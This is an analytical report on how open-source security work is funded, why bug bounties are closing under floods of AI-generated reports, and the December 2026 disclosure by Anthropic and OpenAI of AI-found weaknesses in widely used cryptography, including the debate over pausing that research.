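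Akrites, the industry's shared response team, also relies on engineers and money from its members. Ericsson, for example, is a "Premier member" that provides both. The Linux Foundation says Alpha-Omega supplies the starting money, so some of the companies behind Akrites support it twice, as members and as donors to Alpha-Omega. The announcement gives no total budget or membership fee.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund is smaller but has clearer conditions. The company's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a training programme that comes with $10,000 per project. The project gets $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months. Paying in stages gives maintainers a reason to keep up the work after the training ends. At $100 an hour, the grant covers 100 hours, which is enough to improve a project's defences but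 not to staff them for a year.

### What the money has fixed

Patch the Planet has published some of the most useful results. In its first week, the engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects, which had accepted 37 of them by the time Trail of Bits reported. A later count, in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, covers 72 codebases:

| Stage | Issues | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|
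| Reported and confirmed, no patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch submitted, not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted by the project | 472 | 23% |

The projects had accepted about 70% of the engineers' patches. This suggests that projects accept good patches from specialists fairly quickly, and that the programme mainly lacks people to write them. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote their own fixes for eight privately reported issues and merged them within hours.

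Even with paid engineers, two thirds of the issues had no patch. The accepted share is higher than the roughly 12% of Anthropic's open-source reports known to have led to a patch by November, but the two figures are hard to compare because the projects in Patch the Planet had asked for help and its count may include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

The maintainers Trail of Bits quoted were enthusiastic. One wrote that the findings were all correct and came with patches that needed only minor changes. Another said it would take a while to get through them all. Trail of Bits chose the quotations for a page inviting other projects to apply, so they show that some maintainers were happy but not how many.

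Alpha-Omega has a longer record, with over 70 grants worth more than $20 million in total, an average of a little under $300,000. AWS credits it with helping to fix critical vulnerabilities in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and in PyPI, the main download site for Python software. It also helped the Rust Foundation introduce a safer way to publish packages. But AWS helps fund Alpha-Omega, and these are examples rather than an evaluation. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), which covers 67 projects, is likewise GitHub's own account of what its fund achieved.

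None of these accounts compares the funded projects with similar unfunded ones. Mosk's study comes closest for the Glasswing credits, but it could not isolate their effect. For grants to maintainers, the most useful measure would be how much sooner funded projects shipped fixes than comparable unfunded projects.

### Why bug bounties are closing

Bug bounties made sense when finding flaws took scarce skill and writing a false report took effort. AI has reduced both the skill and the effort needed, so a bounty can be profitable for the sender even when it is ruinous for the project that receives the reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody generates 100 reports for $1 each and one of them earns a $500 reward. The sender makes $400. If each report takes half an hour to check at $100 an hour, the project spends $5,000 on checking and $500 on the reward, all for one flaw.

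Curl ran a bug bounty from 2019 until 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called ending it an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He still accepted some uses of AI, since he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

Curl kept receiving large numbers of reports after it stopped paying rewards for them. It closed its reporting form for all of July so that the maintainers could rest, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*, and delayed its next release by two weeks. In October the project was getting about 10 new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. A bounty might have drawn even more, but plenty of people evidently report flaws without one.

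The curl project then sought unpaid help. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of reports in the past few years were below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw, but saw no alternative because the maintainers were close to their limit.

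A larger scheme, the Internet Bug Bounty, had closed in March. The company HackerOne ran it with money from software companies and rewarded people who found flaws in open-source projects. The scheme had paid researchers more than $1.5 million, according to an InfoWorld report quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It paid only after a project had fixed and published the flaw, so false reports earned nothing. The finder got 80% of each reward and the project got 20%. A $1,000 reward gave the project $200, enough to pay for two hours of work at $100 an hour.

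HackerOne (2026) paused new submissions to its bug bounty fund on 27 March because projects could not fix flaws as fast as they were being found, and it is reconsidering what the fund should reward. Node.js had paid its bounties from the fund since 2016 and had to pause its own programme, according to its notice *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

Companies with far more money have also cut back. In July GitHub split its bounty program into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty program for its open-source software, because it was getting more automated reports and the vast majority were invalid. It promised an update in early 2027.

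*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google still runs its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Google now lists no reward amounts for product vulnerabilities in the frozen bug bounty. Paying for patches fits the new conditions better than a bug bounty does, because contributors have to do some of the repair work to earn anything. Maintainers would still have to review bad patches, though, and curl has already limited each contributor to two open code submissions at a time because of a rise in AI-assisted submissions.

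Honest researchers lose income when bug bounty programs close. Some had already switched from the big Glasswing firms' products to other software, where there may now be fewer bounties.

### Public money

Widely used open-source code is a public good. Every user benefits when somebody pays to fix it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, points to Heartbleed and Log4Shell, each a single flaw in shared code that endangered a huge number of systems. This is a strong argument for supporting the code's maintenance through taxes or through legal duties on the companies that profit from it.

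The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could save maintainers some sorting, but it does not pay the people who write and release the fixes.

Companies also give governments some support. Johnson reports that Anthropic says it has offered models and technical help to more than half of the US states. Its new programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers to help operators of power and water systems, starting with a small group. States that depend on this kind of help have little control over how long it lasts.

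The EU will require manufacturers to share their fixes for open-source components. This will give maintainers some patches that someone else has paid for, but maintainers will still need time to review them.

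## Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI, December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. Both companies published the five-paragraph *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

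The companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can check very little of this. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) complains that the statement finally identifies who made the discoveries but reveals almost nothing about what they are. The statement also lacks a hash of the findings, which Anthropic publishes for software flaws and which would at least let people confirm later what the companies knew in December.

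The best outside support comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

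### Why nobody can simply patch it

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening, and the bank has to prove its identity. Both steps use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are quick to do but extremely slow to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers takes an instant, but working out the primes from the result can take longer than anyone could wait. RSA, the older system, is based on this calculation. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is newer and uses shorter keys, is based on a different one with the same property.

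A weakness in the mathematics is a shortcut for the slow direction. The best publicly known attack on a common type of elliptic curve, with 256-bit keys, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A huge computing cluster doing a billion billion steps per second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method needed only 2⁸⁰ steps (an invented figure), the same cluster would finish in two weeks. Most criminals could not afford such a cluster, but a government might.

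The companies may be in roughly this situation. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics. The companies have not cracked encryption, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Whitehouse likewise did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

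A program that uses weakened cryptography may contain no mistake to correct, unlike one with an ordinary vulnerability, so its maker may have to replace the algorithm. Thousands of companies have built the same algorithm into their products, and both ends of a connection must support the new one before either can stop using the old one. Some devices cannot run the new algorithms, so their owners will have to replace the devices.

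These are the main deadlines for replacing the older algorithms. The US ones come from an executive order of June 2026, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe it:

| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| US agencies | How their most important systems agree on keys | 2030 |
| US agencies | Digital signatures in those systems | 2031 |
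| US agencies | Everything else | 2035 |
| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

The usual 90-day limit on secrecy is poorly suited to a repair that takes years. If the companies published full details after 90 days, almost everyone would still be exposed, but waiting until everyone was ready would mean keeping the secret into the 2030s.

Switching also cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2027 protects the records it sends from then on, but a spy who recorded its traffic in 2024 may later be able to read the records it sent that year.

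### The replacement

The new algorithms were developed to counter a different threat, a quantum computer large enough to reverse the calculations behind both RSA and elliptic curves. Nobody has built one yet. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum cryptography as algorithms designed to withstand such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers, so organisations can use them today.

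NIST, the US standards institute, has approved two main post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding certain points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions is very hard, even though the grid itself is easy to describe. Anthropic and OpenAI say the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses they found, because the mathematics is different.

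On 30 November Anthropic published separate research, also done with AI, describing a quantum attack on some structured lattices. The attack has no practical consequences today, but Anthropic said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", which include those used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The NCSC concluded that the research did not threaten the new standards (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer, and the research did not improve any attack that ordinary computers can run against mainstream lattice cryptography.

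The case for switching to the new algorithms is therefore strong, though partly because the old ones now look worse. Organisations can reduce the risk by using an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both.

### What the warnings gave away

The public first heard of the discoveries from the US government on 2 December. The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". But in a joint statement with two other US agencies that day, the NSA said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's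 *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

Both can be true, because an attack that needs a government's resources is no immediate danger to most people's bank accounts but is a serious one to military information that must stay secret for 30 years. Few readers could have worked that out from the announcements. Britain was more consistent. The NCSC advised urgent action but kept its existing timetable, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

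The agencies did not name any affected algorithm, but the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several methods that the government does not approve, and allowed larger versions of some older algorithms as a stopgap. Within hours, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared what the guidance allowed with what it ruled out. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and a larger curve might do for now.

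That inference could be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any of these methods as weakened, and that none of them is approved for the government's most sensitive systems anyway. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports broader advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery. He told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

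In October, Chainguard needed only a vague hint to find one of the PHP2Shell flaws. A hint about mathematics is probably less useful, because a model can quickly test whether a program crashes but may need months to find a new method of attack. Even so, other researchers who learn that an attack exists will know that the search is worth the effort, and if they also learn which algorithm it affects, they will know where to look.

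Leaving the algorithm unnamed also has a drawback, because an engineer who can replace only one system this year needs to know which one is in most danger. If Valsorda is right, attackers can read the same clues, and ordinary administrators are the most likely to miss them.

### Did the NSA ask the companies to stop?

On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further research limited to a small team working closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

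OpenAI had apparently pulled back somewhat. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Information reported this on 30 November, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). It is not known whether Chen was responding to the NSA.

The NSA has since disputed the reports, saying on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

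In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They defended this kind of testing, saying that they want to know what a model can do before they release it and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models, including those that only their own staff can use, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. None of this rules out the arrangement that The New York Times described, since a small team with restricted access could still be working.

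Cryptographers test an algorithm by trying to break it, so new safeguards that use a classifier to block attacks will also block much of their work. The companies did not say whether they would offer academic cryptographers the kind of verified access that penetration testers can get.

### For and against a pause

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues for disclosing discoveries carefully without slowing research. She says developers should work with governments and cryptographers, and may need to hold back a discovery while others assess it and prepare defences. But people trust an algorithm because many researchers have tried to break it and failed, and a pause would stop that testing. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories" (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age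 of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Her company sells encryption products, though it is not obvious which side of this debate that would favour.

An earlier case supports her. In July Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed the details because the attack affected no system in production. It was much better to find the weakness before banks and browsers adopted HAWK. The next day Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was the best time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was just choosing new ones.

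But HAWK was not yet in use. Research on algorithms already in use is worth stealing, and VandeHei reports that some US intelligence officials fear China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and Mythos Preview reportedly leaked in April.

Defenders also have less to gain from continuing. When a model finds another vulnerability in Firefox, Mozilla can fix it. Another improvement to an attack on an old algorithm gives defenders little they can use, because they already know they have to switch. It may also make the attack affordable to more people long before the switch is finished. On this argument, defenders would lose little from a pause, and it would avoid producing a method that attackers might steal.

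The argument is strongest against turning known weaknesses into practical attacks. It is much weaker against testing ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because a serious flaw in those would do far less harm if it were found now than after everyone has moved to them. It is also much weaker against testing the larger RSA keys that the NSA accepts as a stopgap, because organisations need to know how long they can rely on them. Chen's reported instruction covered lattice problems as well as the older mathematics, so it may have stopped some of the most useful research along with the most dangerous.

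Giving the NSA a say over the remaining research is also a difficulty, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew of the weakness and issued a warning only once AI could find it too. The circumstantial evidence is that the NSA's 2015 list of approved algorithms left out 256-bit curves. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts against Wang's theory, but outsiders cannot settle the question while the details are secret.

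### How long the secret might last

Two companies found weaknesses separately, apparently within a few months of each other. This suggests that keeping a weakness secret may not stop others from finding it, because a discovery that needed rare luck would probably have happened only once. However, the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness or how far apart the discoveries were. They also use similar methods, so their success is weaker evidence that a university or a small company with weaker models could do the same.

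Several groups can together have a high chance of finding a weakness even if each group's chance is modest. If five other groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding the weakness within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 20% is invented, and each group's chance would rise as models improved. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

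Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Nobody has shown that the same gap applies to cryptography research. If it does, counting from December, anyone would first be able to download a model capable of similar discoveries sometime between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI should have switched most of their own systems by then, but the first of the US and British government deadlines would still be more than three years away.

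Rumours may shorten the time further. On the morning of 5 December, Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days. The US government, the NCSC and at least one outside company knew something about the discovery before the joint statement, and more people will have to learn of it as organisations prepare.

About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and people who use reputable services and install automatic updates will get the remaining protection without doing anything else. It will be harder to protect machines that nobody updates and organisations that don't know where they use the old algorithms.
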